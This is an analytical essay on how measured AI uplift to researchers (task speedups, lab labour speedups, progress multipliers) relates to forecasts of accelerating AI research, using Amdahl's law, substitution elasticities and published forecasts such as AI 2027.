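# What measured AI uplift to researchers says about later acceleration of AI research

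## What is being inferred from measured uplift

Companies that build AI models now use those models to help build the next ones. The gain is usually called uplift, meaning how many times faster a person or team gets the same work done with AI than without it. At an uplift of 1.5, work that used to take three weeks takes two. Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure uplift by running trials, polling staff and tracking how fast new models improve. Results range from a slowdown among experienced programmers using AI tools in an early 2025 trial to an outside estimate in November 2026 that one lab's pace of progress had roughly doubled.

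Measured uplift gets attention mostly because it might help predict how AI research will accelerate. If AI speeds up AI research, the research yields better AI, which could speed it up further and might eventually lead to runaway acceleration. People who doubt that this will happen cite small uplift figures, and people who expect it soon cite large ones. Both groups infer what later tools will do from what present tools do, which is harder than it looks.

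### The work, and how it could run away

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of improving AI systems into four stages. First, researchers come up with ideas, such as a change to the training procedure or a guess at why a model behaves oddly, and decide which to test. Second, they design an experiment, which mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting data. Third, they run the experiment. A small one may only require starting a program, while a large one requires spreading the computation over many machines and watching for failures. Fourth, they analyse the results, which suggest the next ideas. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes how this loop leads to a finished model. Teams debug ideas at very small scale, try the better ones at larger and larger scales, and use those that still work in the big training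 run, which takes up most of a project's computing power.

AI helps with some research tasks more than others. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, divides the tasks between research engineers, who write code, fix bugs and keep experiments from crashing, and research scientists, who form hypotheses, choose among ideas and decide who gets computing power. At the time, most of AI's value was in the engineering work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still falls well short of them at choosing what to aim for. Skill at choosing which problems and experiments are worth doing is usually called research taste.

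Research is also only one source of AI progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) distinguishes progress from computing power, which developers increase by buying more or better chips, from progress in software, which covers everything else: model design, training methods, data, and the tools around the finished system. A software-only intelligence explosion would be a runaway rise in AI capability driven by AI improving AI software, without more or better chips. AI systems that could do all of the research would find software improvements that made them better researchers on the same hardware, and then find more. Such a loop is more likely in software than in hardware because a lab can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production.

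Diminishing returns work against the loop. Researchers make the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more effort. The loop accelerates only if each round of improvement adds more research ability than the next round requires. Otherwise it fades. People who model the loop disagree about how far it would go. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* forecasts at least several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of progress, while Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom it cites as sceptics, doubt that the loop would last beyond one.

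### Four quantities, one of which is usually missing its label

A claim such as "AI makes research four times faster" can mean at least four things. They are easier to tell apart using the example of a hypothetical researcher who works forty hours a week, spending twenty on writing and debugging code and twenty on choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish, reading the results and talking to colleagues.

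*Task speedup* is how many times faster one kind of task gets done with AI. Suppose AI makes this researcher's coding ten times faster, so twenty hours of work now takes two.

*One researcher's uplift* is the speedup across their whole job. If AI cuts twenty hours of a forty-hour week to two and leaves the other twenty unchanged, the same work takes twenty-two hours, an uplift of about 1.8.

*The speedup of a lab's total research labour* covers all of its staff. If half of them resemble this researcher and the rest code for only ten hours a week, a lighter coder's week shrinks from forty hours to thirty-one. Together, one person of each kind does eighty hours of work in fifty-three, a speedup of 1.5. Even that speedup requires the lab to shift work around so that nobody waits for anyone else. In practice people do wait, and Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck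 once its staff began to produce much more code.

*The progress multiplier* is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would without AI's help in research. It depends on computing power as well as labour, because researchers must run experiments to test their ideas. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* roughly estimates the pace of algorithmic progress as the speed of labour raised to the power 0.55, times the computing power for experiments raised to the power 0.45. If computing power is fixed, labour that is 1.5 times faster makes algorithmic progress about 1.25 times faster. Redwood Research also guesses that algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the remaining third, which faster researchers don't speed up. The progress multiplier is then about 1.17 (two thirds of 1.25, plus one third).

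So a tenfold speedup in coding makes AI progress 17 per cent faster, and the difference between the two figures is not due to measurement error.

The constants in the last step are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. With Redwood Research's preferred values, labour that is four times faster makes AI progress about 1.75 times faster. That figure ranges from 1.3 to 2.1 across the labour exponents it considers somewhat plausible (0.3 to 0.7). Estimates of the labour speedup needed to double the pace of AI progress also differ. Redwood Research puts it at a little over fivefold, and says the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies around eightfold. Anthropic had written that a doubling would need roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing. If that uplift was the fourfold gain its staff had reported, the requirement would be about fortyfold.

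The labour speedup can also be inferred from overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a doubling of the overall rate of progress. Training compute still contributes at its old rate, so algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because both the doubling and AI's part in it are uncertain. If labour and experimental compute are equally important, the labour speedup is the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times. She then raises her guess to about 10 because a lab that has been moving fast for months has already used up many of its easier ideas. The same lab could therefore have a progress multiplier of 2 and a labour speedup of 10 at the same time.

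Even the claim that AI makes a company's staff "four times as productive" is ambiguous. It might mean that AI is worth as much as having everyone work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. It might mean that AI is worth as much as having four times as many staff, which is a much smaller benefit because forty people rarely finish a project in a quarter of the time that ten need. Or it might mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, although some of them may be tasks that nobody would have done by hand. Redwood Research distinguishes these three meanings from one another and from the fraction of work that AI does, such as its share of lines of code, which it says is very hard to convert into any of them. The conversion to a progress multiplier needs the first of the three.

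The word "multiplier" is also easy to misread. Kokotajlo and Lifland use "AI R&D progress multiplier" for software progress alone. If algorithms drive two thirds of progress in AI capabilities, a multiplier of 2 in their sense is about 1.7 for capabilities as a whole.

### The argument in steps

The sceptical inference from measured uplift goes roughly like this:

1. AI already helps AI researchers.
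2. The measured help is small.
3. The size of today's help is a good guide to the size of the help that more capable AI will give later. (*Amdahl's law counts against this premise.*)
4. So later AI will not make AI research accelerate rapidly.

Measurement can test whether AI helps researchers and whether it helps only a little, provided that everyone says which of the four quantities they have measured. The conclusion also depends on the often unstated claim that today's help is a guide to later help.

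In computer science, Amdahl's law describes programs that engineers have sped up only in part. The part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. The invented researcher's coding became ten times faster, which gave an uplift of 1.8. If AI improved until coding was a hundred times faster, the two hours of coding would shrink to twelve minutes. The AI would be far better by any ordinary standard, but the uplift would rise only to just under 2. If AI instead made the remaining twenty hours of work ten times faster, with coding still at its original tenfold speedup, the week's work would take four hours and the uplift would be 10.

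The figure therefore mostly tracked the work that AI had not yet reached. An uplift of 1.8 is compatible both with AI soon taking over the rest of the job and with AI never doing so. A small uplift gives sceptics little support, because people who expect an explosion also expect a small uplift while some essential tasks remain slow.

The law does not support the opposite conclusion. Toner and colleagues describe a future in which AI writes the code and runs the experiments but cannot devise whole new research programmes, so human researchers still set the pace. Someone who expects that future can defend the third premise directly, by arguing that the tasks AI has taken over so far are unusually easy to describe and check, and that the remaining ones are different in kind. That argument is serious, but it concerns the remaining tasks and would be equally strong if the measured uplift were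 twice as high.

Inferring from a large measured uplift that an explosion is close also requires a premise linking present uplift to future uplift, since a high uplift might be near a ceiling. Cotra states such a premise openly. She warns that superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, and she calls the extrapolation naive.

### Two paths that start in the same place

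The word "rapidly" in that argument's conclusion needs a more precise meaning. *Smooth acceleration* means that AI research speeds up gradually over many years as automation spreads. *Abrupt acceleration* means that it becomes many times faster within about a year or two, after a long period of small gains. The two differ in how the pace of research changes over time, so a single measurement cannot be an example of either.

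In the example, the uplift measured this week is 1.8 no matter how soon AI takes over the other twenty hours. If AI takes over the choosing, reading and coordinating gradually, the researcher's uplift might take fifteen years to rise from 1.8 towards 10. If two generations of models learn all of it within eighteen months, the uplift rises as much in eighteen months.

In published scenarios too, a small early boost is compatible with very different outcomes. Toner and colleagues describe an explosive case in which AI at first speeds up research by perhaps 20 per cent, and the boost then grows to 10 times, 100 times and 1,000 times as AI takes on more of the work and the faster research removes successive obstacles. They also describe a "fizzle", in which automation spreads but each round of research yields too little to sustain the next, and an "expanding pie", in which progress keeps requiring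 new kinds of work that only people can do. An early boost of 20 per cent would be consistent with all three. Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose forecast is among the most abrupt, suppose that the first AI to outdo the best human coders makes coding about a hundred times faster. They give it a research multiplier of only 5, because the research still has to wait for experiments to run and for people to decide what to try next. Their median guess for the time from that point to AI that far exceeds the best people at every cognitive task is about one year, with wide error margins.

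At the July 2025 workshop, experts who expected fast progress and those who expected a plateau could each explain away evidence against their view. For instance, models of the time were clumsy with a mouse and keyboard. Those who expected a plateau could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could attribute it to a flaw in the software tools that would soon be fixed. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data on automation might not settle the dispute in advance.

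### How small is "modest"?

During 2026, the meaning of a "modest" speedup for a whole lab shifted to between about 1.3 and 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In November, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier pace, with 1.3 and 3 times both plausible, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the gain (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

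That is still far below what explosion scenarios describe. Toner and colleagues' explosive path reaches 10 times and then 1,000, and Kokotajlo and Lifland give multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000 for software progress at their later milestones. Using Redwood Research's constants, tenfold overall progress would require research labour about 130 times faster than unaided people, but Redwood trusts its formula only for labour speedups below thirtyfold.

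Yet the distance from 2 to 10 may be a poor measure of how much automation is left to come. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) records interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies, who considered a lab where thirty digital copies replaced each employee, each copy thinking thirty times faster than a human. Although that is 900 times the mental labour, they guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI progress would be only 2 to 20 times faster, because experiments would still have to wait for chips. The sample is small and comes from the interviewers' own networks. But if the low end of the range is right, a lab at twice its old pace already has about as much acceleration as full automation would bring, and if the high end is right, most of the acceleration is still to come.

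## How much speedup partial automation should produce

Amdahl's law needs two numbers. The automated share, *p*, is the fraction of research work that AI now does or greatly speeds up, counted by the time that work took before AI. The task speedup, *s*, is how many times faster that fraction now goes. Suppose the whole job used to take one unit of time. The part AI has not reached still takes 1 − p. The rest used to take p and now takes p/s. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the uplift, *S*:

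S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

For the researcher who spends half the week coding and now codes ten times faster, p is 0.5 and s is 10, so S is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. As s increases further, p/s approaches zero and S approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p).

| Automated share (p) | Uplift at s = 10 | Uplift as s grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 10 |
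| 0.99 | 9.17 | 100 |

Moving p from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the ceiling on speedup from 2 to 2.5. Moving it from 0.9 to 0.99, a slightly smaller step, raises the ceiling from 10 to 100. The ceiling depends only on the work left over, which the first step cuts by a fifth and the second by nine tenths.

If 30 per cent of the work is automated, replacing a tool that does that part ten times faster with one that does it instantly raises the uplift only from 1.37 to 1.43. Most trials would be too small to detect that difference.

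By the same arithmetic, steady automation can produce uplift that rises slowly at first and then sharply. Suppose AI takes over another ten percentage points of research each year, always at a tenfold speedup, starting from 30 per cent. The uplift in successive years would be 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.2, 2.7, 3.6, 5.3 and 10. A straight line through the first four readings would predict about 3.2 for the eighth year. This example assumes that automation continues at the same pace through the last tenth of the work. If that tenth is the hardest, as many people who expect a plateau believe, the first four readings would be the same but the uplift would stall at around 5.

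### Doing more of what has become cheap

When AI speeds up one research task, researchers can do more of it. Once code takes almost no time to write, they can try four versions of an experiment instead of one, or build a tool that makes the results easier to read. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this because it assumes that research needs its tasks in fixed proportions.

Economists describe this latitude with the elasticity of substitution, σ, a number for how easily more of one kind of task can make up for less of another. If coding takes a tenth of the hours it used to, a researcher does 10^σ times as much coding for each unit of other work. At σ = 0 the proportions stay fixed. At σ = 0.5 the researcher does about three times as much coding per unit of other work, and at σ = 1 ten times as much. If researchers pick the mix that gets the most done, the uplift is:

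S = [(1 − p) + p·s^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

Setting σ to 0 gives back Amdahl's law. At exactly σ = 1 the exponent would require dividing by zero, but as σ approaches 1 the formula approaches s^p. For the researcher with p = 0.5, it gives these results:

| Elasticity (σ) | Hours spent coding in a 40-hour week, at s = 10 | Uplift at s = 10 | Uplift as s grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
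| 0.5 | 9.6 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 20 | 3.2 | no ceiling |

The second column shows the researcher spending fewer hours on coding after AI makes it faster. At any elasticity (σ) below 1, people do more coding than before but in less time, and they spend the freed hours on tasks that AI has not sped up. They shift hours towards the faster task only if σ is above 1. Changes in how researchers spend their weeks after adopting a tool are therefore evidence about σ. The evidence is rough because novelty and pressure from managers also affect how people spend their time.

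If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is below 1, the speedup still has a ceiling, but a higher one than Amdahl's. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 4x with half of the work automated and 100x with nine tenths automated. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, so a fast enough coder could produce any uplift without speeding up the other half of the job. That is hard to believe, because writing more code can't replace looking at the results. Substitution is probably easy at first and gets harder as the mix of work becomes more lopsided. If so, an elasticity estimated from today's modest changes would be too high for a world where code takes almost no time to write.

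### What a fixed supply of computing power takes back

These figures cover only labour, but experiments also need computing power. If computing power stays fixed, Redwood Research's rough formula converts labour speedups of 1.8, 2.3 and 3.2 into progress multipliers of about 1.26, 1.39 and 1.59. A tenfold speedup on half of the research would therefore make AI progress about 26 to 59 per cent faster, depending on the elasticity.

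A progress multiplier is weak evidence of how much research a lab has automated. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. If AI caused all of that, Redwood's constants imply that labour became about 5.3 times faster. If AI speeds up the tasks it reaches tenfold, it must have reached 90 per cent of the work at σ = 0, 83 per cent at σ = 0.5 or 72 per cent at σ = 1. If it speeds them up a hundredfold, it need only have reached 36 per cent at σ = 1. The same doubling is therefore consistent with about a tenth of the work being left to automate, or with nearly two thirds.

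Redwood's formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power, so faster labour always helps, though less and less. If the elasticity is instead 0.5, with the same weights, the pace of algorithmic progress is 1/(0.55/L + 0.45), where L is the labour speedup, and it can never exceed about 2.2. At L = 1.8 the two versions give 1.39 and 1.33, a difference too small to detect with present measurements, but at L = 30 they give 6.5 and 2.1. Measurements of small speedups therefore provide little evidence about how much a shortage of chips would slow a fully automated lab, which is one of the main disagreements about an intelligence explosion.

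### Anthropic's model of scientific research

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) applies similar reasoning to science as a whole, using 207,000 research sessions and a model of how far AI could speed up discovery. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news summary of the study, the model implies that widespread use of current AI by scientists would multiply research output by 1.96 in computer science, 2.02 in statistics and 1.41 in chemistry. If AI did every non-physical step, it would multiply output by 15 to 16 in fields such as computing and mathematics, but only by three to four in biology, chemistry and materials science, where physical work takes about 40 per cent of researchers' time. These are model estimates, and nobody has observed gains of this size.

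The Chinese outlet 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026) gives the assumptions behind these figures. Anthropic scored thousands of research tasks by how well AI could handle them, then used scientists' survey answers to assign AI 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the human hours on each task. AI's share came to between 27 and 52 per cent of research hours, with a median of 38. In the model, an hour of a researcher's time costs $95, and replacing it takes 0.2 hours of an AI agent at $30 an hour, or $6.

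Dividing 95 by 6 gives 15.8, which serves as s. With p = 0.52, the top of the range, Amdahl's law then gives an uplift of 1.95, close to the reported figures for computer science and statistics. If the AI were free, the same p would give 2.1, so the near-doubling comes mostly from the judgement that present AI could take over about half of the hours.

The 16-fold gain, on the other hand, comes almost entirely from the ratio of the cost of human work to the cost of AI. Once AI does all the work, output on a fixed budget rises by that ratio, and 新智元 notes that halving the price of AI would double the gain. The gain is in research per dollar, so it might mean sixteen projects running side by side, each as slow as before. That would help an AI lab much less than one project finished sixteen times sooner.

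The laboratory sciences show that the model must allow some substitution between tasks. With 40 per cent of the work untouched, strict Amdahl's law caps the speedup at 2.5 times even if everything else takes no time, but the reported figure is three to four times. An elasticity of substitution of 0.5 gives 3.3. The present-day figures may still fit the strict law because AI currently does part of many tasks instead of the whole of a few. If AI does half of almost every task, no task becomes much faster than the others, so researchers gain little by shifting their effort between them. A middle scenario, with three quarters of the non-physical work automated, is harder to fit. 新智元 puts the speedup in computer science at nearly 8 times, while the strict law gives 3.4 and an elasticity of 0.5 gives 5.2. An elasticity of 1 would fit that figure, but it would also put the fully automated laboratory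 sciences above 5, which is too high, so the middle figure deserves less weight than the other two.

Park (2026) stresses in a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, that Anthropic presents the scenarios as consequences of assumptions, not as forecasts. The weakest assumption is probably the automated share, since a language model produced the scores behind it. Park also reports that the study's breakdown of research time leaves out teaching, reviewing and other duties, which take an estimated 63 per cent of researchers' time. Doubling the speed of research would therefore not double the speed of a researcher's whole job.

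These estimates may not carry over directly to AI labs. Park reports that specialists in AI and machine learning make up 1.2 per cent of the world's researchers but account for 15.2 per cent of the research sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the automated share in their field may well be above the average for computer science. But Radar Digital notes that the model does not fully account for spending on equipment and materials, which for an AI lab means computing power. Redwood's formula converts a labour speedup of 1.96 into a progress multiplier of about 1.3, and a speedup of 16 into only 3.4. The 3.4 is a generous estimate, because the formula assumes that staff work faster, and the speedup of 16 may only mean that there are more of them.

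The usage data also give some idea of what remains to be automated. Scientists in the survey rated generating ideas as the activity that matters most for new discoveries, yet Radar Digital reports that it accounts for 4.2 per cent of research sessions in Claude and 2.1 per cent in Claude Code, compared with 33.7 and 48.1 per cent for data analysis. A count of sessions is a poor guide to influence, since one good suggestion can redirect months of work, so these shares don't establish that ideas are a bottleneck AI has not reached. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use, but scientists exploring research directions often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate.

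### Seven hours a week

Anthropic's model starts from what AI could do, but uplift can also be estimated from the time scientists say AI already saves them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed 637 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. In a forty-hour week, that means doing forty hours' work in about thirty-three, an uplift of about 1.2.

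Different combinations of p and s can produce a saving of this size. AI that does a fifth of the work ten times faster saves about seven hours, and so does AI that does 35 per cent of the work twice as fast. If AI did those tasks instantly, the uplift would rise to 1.25 in the first case and 1.54 in the second. To distinguish the two cases, the survey would have to record which tasks scientists use AI for and how much faster each one has become.

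The figure is also self-reported, and probably high. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, points out that the scientists came from online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users. Codreanu told Hall that 89 per cent of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking the AI's output, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved do not already account for checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it has an uplift of 1.15. Checking also limits s, because a tool that drafts an analysis in a minute saves little time if the scientist needs an hour to check it. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed more expertise.

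What happens to the saved hours is more informative than their number. Most go back into research, but about 44 per cent of the scientists in a study by Codreanu and colleagues said their main bottleneck had shifted downstream, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

Amdahl's law optimistically assumes that one worker finishes the fast task early and moves straight on to the slow one. Many laboratories are closer to a production line. If a group can devise ten experiments a week but its equipment can run only four, devising them ten times faster lengthens the backlog and still leaves the group running four. The uplift in finished experiments is 1, meaning no speedup, even though everyone who devises experiments truthfully reports saving time. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?*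 (2026) reports a similar result from a trial in which researchers given Claude Code started 14 per cent more projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers after six months.

The production-line comparison is too pessimistic because a longer list of candidates lets the group pick better ones. If the four experiments it runs are the most promising of a hundred instead of ten, it may learn more from the same equipment. It might also write better simulations and use them to discard weak candidates before testing them at the bench. Measures of hours saved or experiments run don't capture either gain, and both are central to the dispute over how far Amdahl's law limits AI research.

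### Newman's objection to AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast is part of the AI 2027 scenario. Steve Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out that the 2027 model starts from well over a century of human work, the median estimate for reaching superintelligence without AI tools or more computing power. The model then compresses that work into a few years by having AI speed up research, eventually more than a thousandfold. Newman argues that speedups this large require AI to accelerate almost every part of the research process. Besides designing and running experiments, a lab has to clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs, test for safety and judge whether a model's answers to subjective questions are good. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others, and the list is growing as models become more complex.

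Under strict Amdahl's law, a 2,000-fold speedup requires AI to accelerate all but 1.2 minutes of a forty-hour week. At an elasticity (σ) of 0.5, the exception can be about 54 minutes, which is still only about 2 per cent of the week but much easier to imagine. Much of the disagreement about extreme speedups is about the value of σ.

AI 2027 anticipates the objection with the example of an AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but worse at implementing them. Implementation takes half of the researchers' time and does not get any faster, so by Amdahl's law the uplift cannot exceed a factor of 2. But if the AI picks much better experiments, the lab learns more from each one, and progress can more than double. Amdahl's law limits how much sooner the same work can be finished, and here the work itself has changed. Newman answers that progress is not simply the product of two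 factors, since research consists of many different activities and good choices cannot make up for a shortfall in all of them. He also expected AI to become good at choosing experiments well after it became good at implementing them, too late to explain the early part of the acceleration.

The broader reply is that people reorganise work around whatever is slow. The standard version in computer science is Gustafson's law, which starts from the observation that people with faster machines tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones early. If the researcher who spends half the week coding keeps coding for twenty hours at ten times the speed, they do ten times as much coding and the same amount of everything else, or 5.5 times as much work in total. Amdahl's law gives 1.8 for the same tool. Which number is closer depends on whether ten times as much code is ten times as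 useful to the research. Sometimes it nearly is, as when a lab uses the extra code to catch mistakes before they waste an expensive training run, but a lab that already has more code than it can test gains almost nothing.

Reorganisation is a good reason to distrust the strict law, especially over years, when labs can redesign projects, buy equipment and change what they study. But it does not remove the bottleneck by itself. The growing backlogs in the survey suggest that, in much of science, work had piled up at the slow stages faster than people could reorganise it. AI research involves less waiting for physical work, but its experiments still need chips.

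Another reply is that AI may also accelerate work at which it is not superhuman. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, and AI is superhuman at all but ten, which together make up 1 per cent of the work. Amdahl's law then appears to cap the speedup at 100 times. But if AI is just as good as people at those ten but runs thirty times faster, the cap rises to 3,000 times. An activity holds everything back only if AI cannot do it acceptably at any speed, or if something outside the lab's control sets its pace. A commenter under Newman's essay made a related argument about pure mathematics, assumed for simplicity to need no computing power for experiments. A billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all running a thousand times faster, would surely speed up the subject more than a thousandfold. Newman's objections apply about as well to that case as to AI research, so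 the commenter thought that a case against very large multipliers had to rest on computing power.

Newman largely conceded, writing that his statements about Amdahl's law had mostly depended on a misunderstanding of the scenario's milestones. AI 2027's "superhuman AI researcher" can do the whole job of the best human researcher, so the tasks that would otherwise be bottlenecks are automated by definition, and the law no longer limits the speedup. The law still limits the speedup before then, while people must do part of the job. AI 2027's median estimate is that going from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher would take 3.4 years of unaided human work, which a fivefold multiplier would cut to about eight months. Someone can accept the multipliers for a fully automated lab and still expect this transition to take much longer if they think, as Newman did, that the job includes many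 more kinds of work than coding and experiments.

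## What fast and slow forecasts predicted, and how far a measurement should move them

If two forecasters disagree about whether AI research will accelerate abruptly, but in 2025 both predicted an uplift of about 1.3 for the following year, a trial that finds 1.3 favors neither view. If one of them had predicted 5, the same result would almost have settled the disagreement. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the probability of an observation on one view by its probability on the other. A ratio near 1 means the observation barely helps in choosing between them.

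The value of the uplift figures as evidence therefore depends on what people predicted before they saw them.

### The most abrupt forecast started small

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, and gives a multiplier for the company's algorithmic progress at each stage. The table takes the end-of-2026 value from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the later milestones from Kokotajlo and Lifland, and the other figures from the scenario and its website.

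| Date in the scenario | Multiplier for algorithmic progress | State of AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 1.13 | Tools available at publication |
| August 2025 | 1.21 | Unreliable early agents |
| December 2025 | 1.30 | First agent built to help with AI research |
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Strong coder that needs close management |
| End of 2026 | 1.9 | Improved versions of the same agent |
| January 2027 | 3 | Almost as good as top experts at research engineering |
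| March 2027 | 5 | Superhuman coder |
| August 2027 | 25 | Superhuman AI researcher |
| November 2027 | 250 | AI researcher vastly better than any human |
| December 2027 | 2,000 | Superintelligence |

In the scenario, the multiplier rises from 1.13 in April 2025 to 1.9 at the end of 2026, then rises about a thousandfold over the next twelve months. A measurement of 1.3 in December 2025 would have matched both the scenario exactly and the expectations of many people who think the scenario is absurd.

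A trial that times people at work measures the speed of research labour, so its result has to be converted to compare it with these multipliers. By Redwood Research's rough formula, multipliers of 1.13, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.9 require research labour to go about 1.25, 1.6, 2.1 and 3.2 times as fast, respectively. If a trial in December 2025 had found AI researchers working 20 per cent faster, its result would have fallen slightly short of the scenario.

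The forecast was also very uncertain. The AI Futures Project thought that events in 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than the scenario. Kokotajlo and Lifland got their multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder by multiplying several guesses. Temporarily giving one team most of the computing power might speed research up by 1.5 to 3 times, running smaller experiments by 1.2 to 2, wasting less computation by 1.2 to 2, and running more elaborate experiments by 1.1 to 1.5. They took a little off because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. The product was 5.8, with a 90 per cent range from 3.4 to 10, and they rounded it down. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. They thought this was too high, so they relied on surveys of researchers and settled on 25.

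*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a companion document from the same month, reports Nikola Jurkovic's guess that chatbots and coding assistants from 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 per cent faster. He guessed that the first AI to match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people up to a day, would make it 5 to 60 per cent faster. Lifland roughly agreed. They wrote that such an AI might raise many researchers' productivity by 50 per cent, but that this could speed up algorithmic progress by only 15 per cent because computing power is limited.

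### Later forecasts kept the small start

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the calculations behind the AI 2027 scenario. The new model predicted much less help from AI before coding was fully automated. Its median estimate for the start of 2026 was that AI coding tools were worth as much as having 1.8 times as many software engineers. The model treats this as equivalent to the same engineers working about 1.34 times as fast (the square root of 1.8), since extra people get in each other's way. It still gave a 38 per cent chance that the period from superhuman coder to superintelligence would be as short as AI 2027's median, about a year.

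The forecasters could lower the early figures without ruling out the explosion because early speedups come mostly from coding, while the speed of the later stages depends mainly on how fast AI's research taste improves and how quickly good ideas become harder to find. A measurement of how much faster programmers work in 2026 provides little information about either of those rates.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa, uses a still simpler model. Kwa assumed strict Amdahl's law, with AI doing its part of the work almost instantly. He put the automated share of the work between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which gives an uplift factor of 1.33 to 2.

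In the model, the automated share then rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Effective compute combines the computing power that goes into an AI model with the efficiency of its algorithms. In an example from METR (2025), a developer quadruples its effective compute by doubling its computing power and halving the amount its algorithms need for the same performance. Kwa guessed that going from 50 to 73 per cent automation would take between about 4.5 and 67 times more effective compute. Better software raises effective compute, which automates more research and so speeds up further software improvements.

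Kwa's model gives labour a low weight compared with computing power. With his exponents, an uplift of 1.33 to 2 makes software progress only about 3 to 27 per cent faster. Yet the model's median date for 99 per cent automation is 2032, and in most of its runs research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times today's level by 2035, even though the model never reaches full automation and doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill. The rise isn't abrupt, since it takes more than six years, but the 2026 figure alone would give a sceptic no reason to expect it.

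These 2026 values are weaker predictions than those of April 2025 because they are model inputs. Kwa took his from other models and from asking around, and the AI Futures Project revised its own as surveys and trials came in. A measurement that matches a model's starting value confirms that value but doesn't test the model's forecast of what follows.

### Slow forecasts rarely needed a smaller number

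People who expect slow change have mostly described it in words. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, includes a slow scenario in which reasoning models keep getting impressive benchmark results, but only on self-contained tasks with clear right answers. Scientists and engineers learn to pick such tasks out of their work and hand them to AI. These tasks are only part of the job, so the effect is smaller than expected (the essay cites Amdahl's law). A scientist in that scenario might well report an uplift of 1.3 or 1.5.

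Other sceptics doubt later stages of the acceleration. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, for example, question how far the software loop would go once a lab is automated. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a blog critique of AI 2027, examines what a 2,500-fold speedup would take. A lab could achieve it by choosing experiments ten times better, learning five times more from each, avoiding the bugs that waste half of them, and running each on a twenty-fifth of the computing power. The critique calls any one of these a remarkable achievement. The difficulty is a good reason to doubt the bottom rows of the table, but it has no bearing on whether the multiplier in early 2026 was 1.2 or 1.5.

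Some doubters did make near-term predictions. When the scenario came out, one reader thought the AI it described for early 2026 was very plausible but doubted that it would make algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster. The reader was probably right. By the AI Futures Project's own later estimate, AI made coding 1.34 times as fast, which by Redwood's formula would speed up algorithmic progress by less than 20 per cent.

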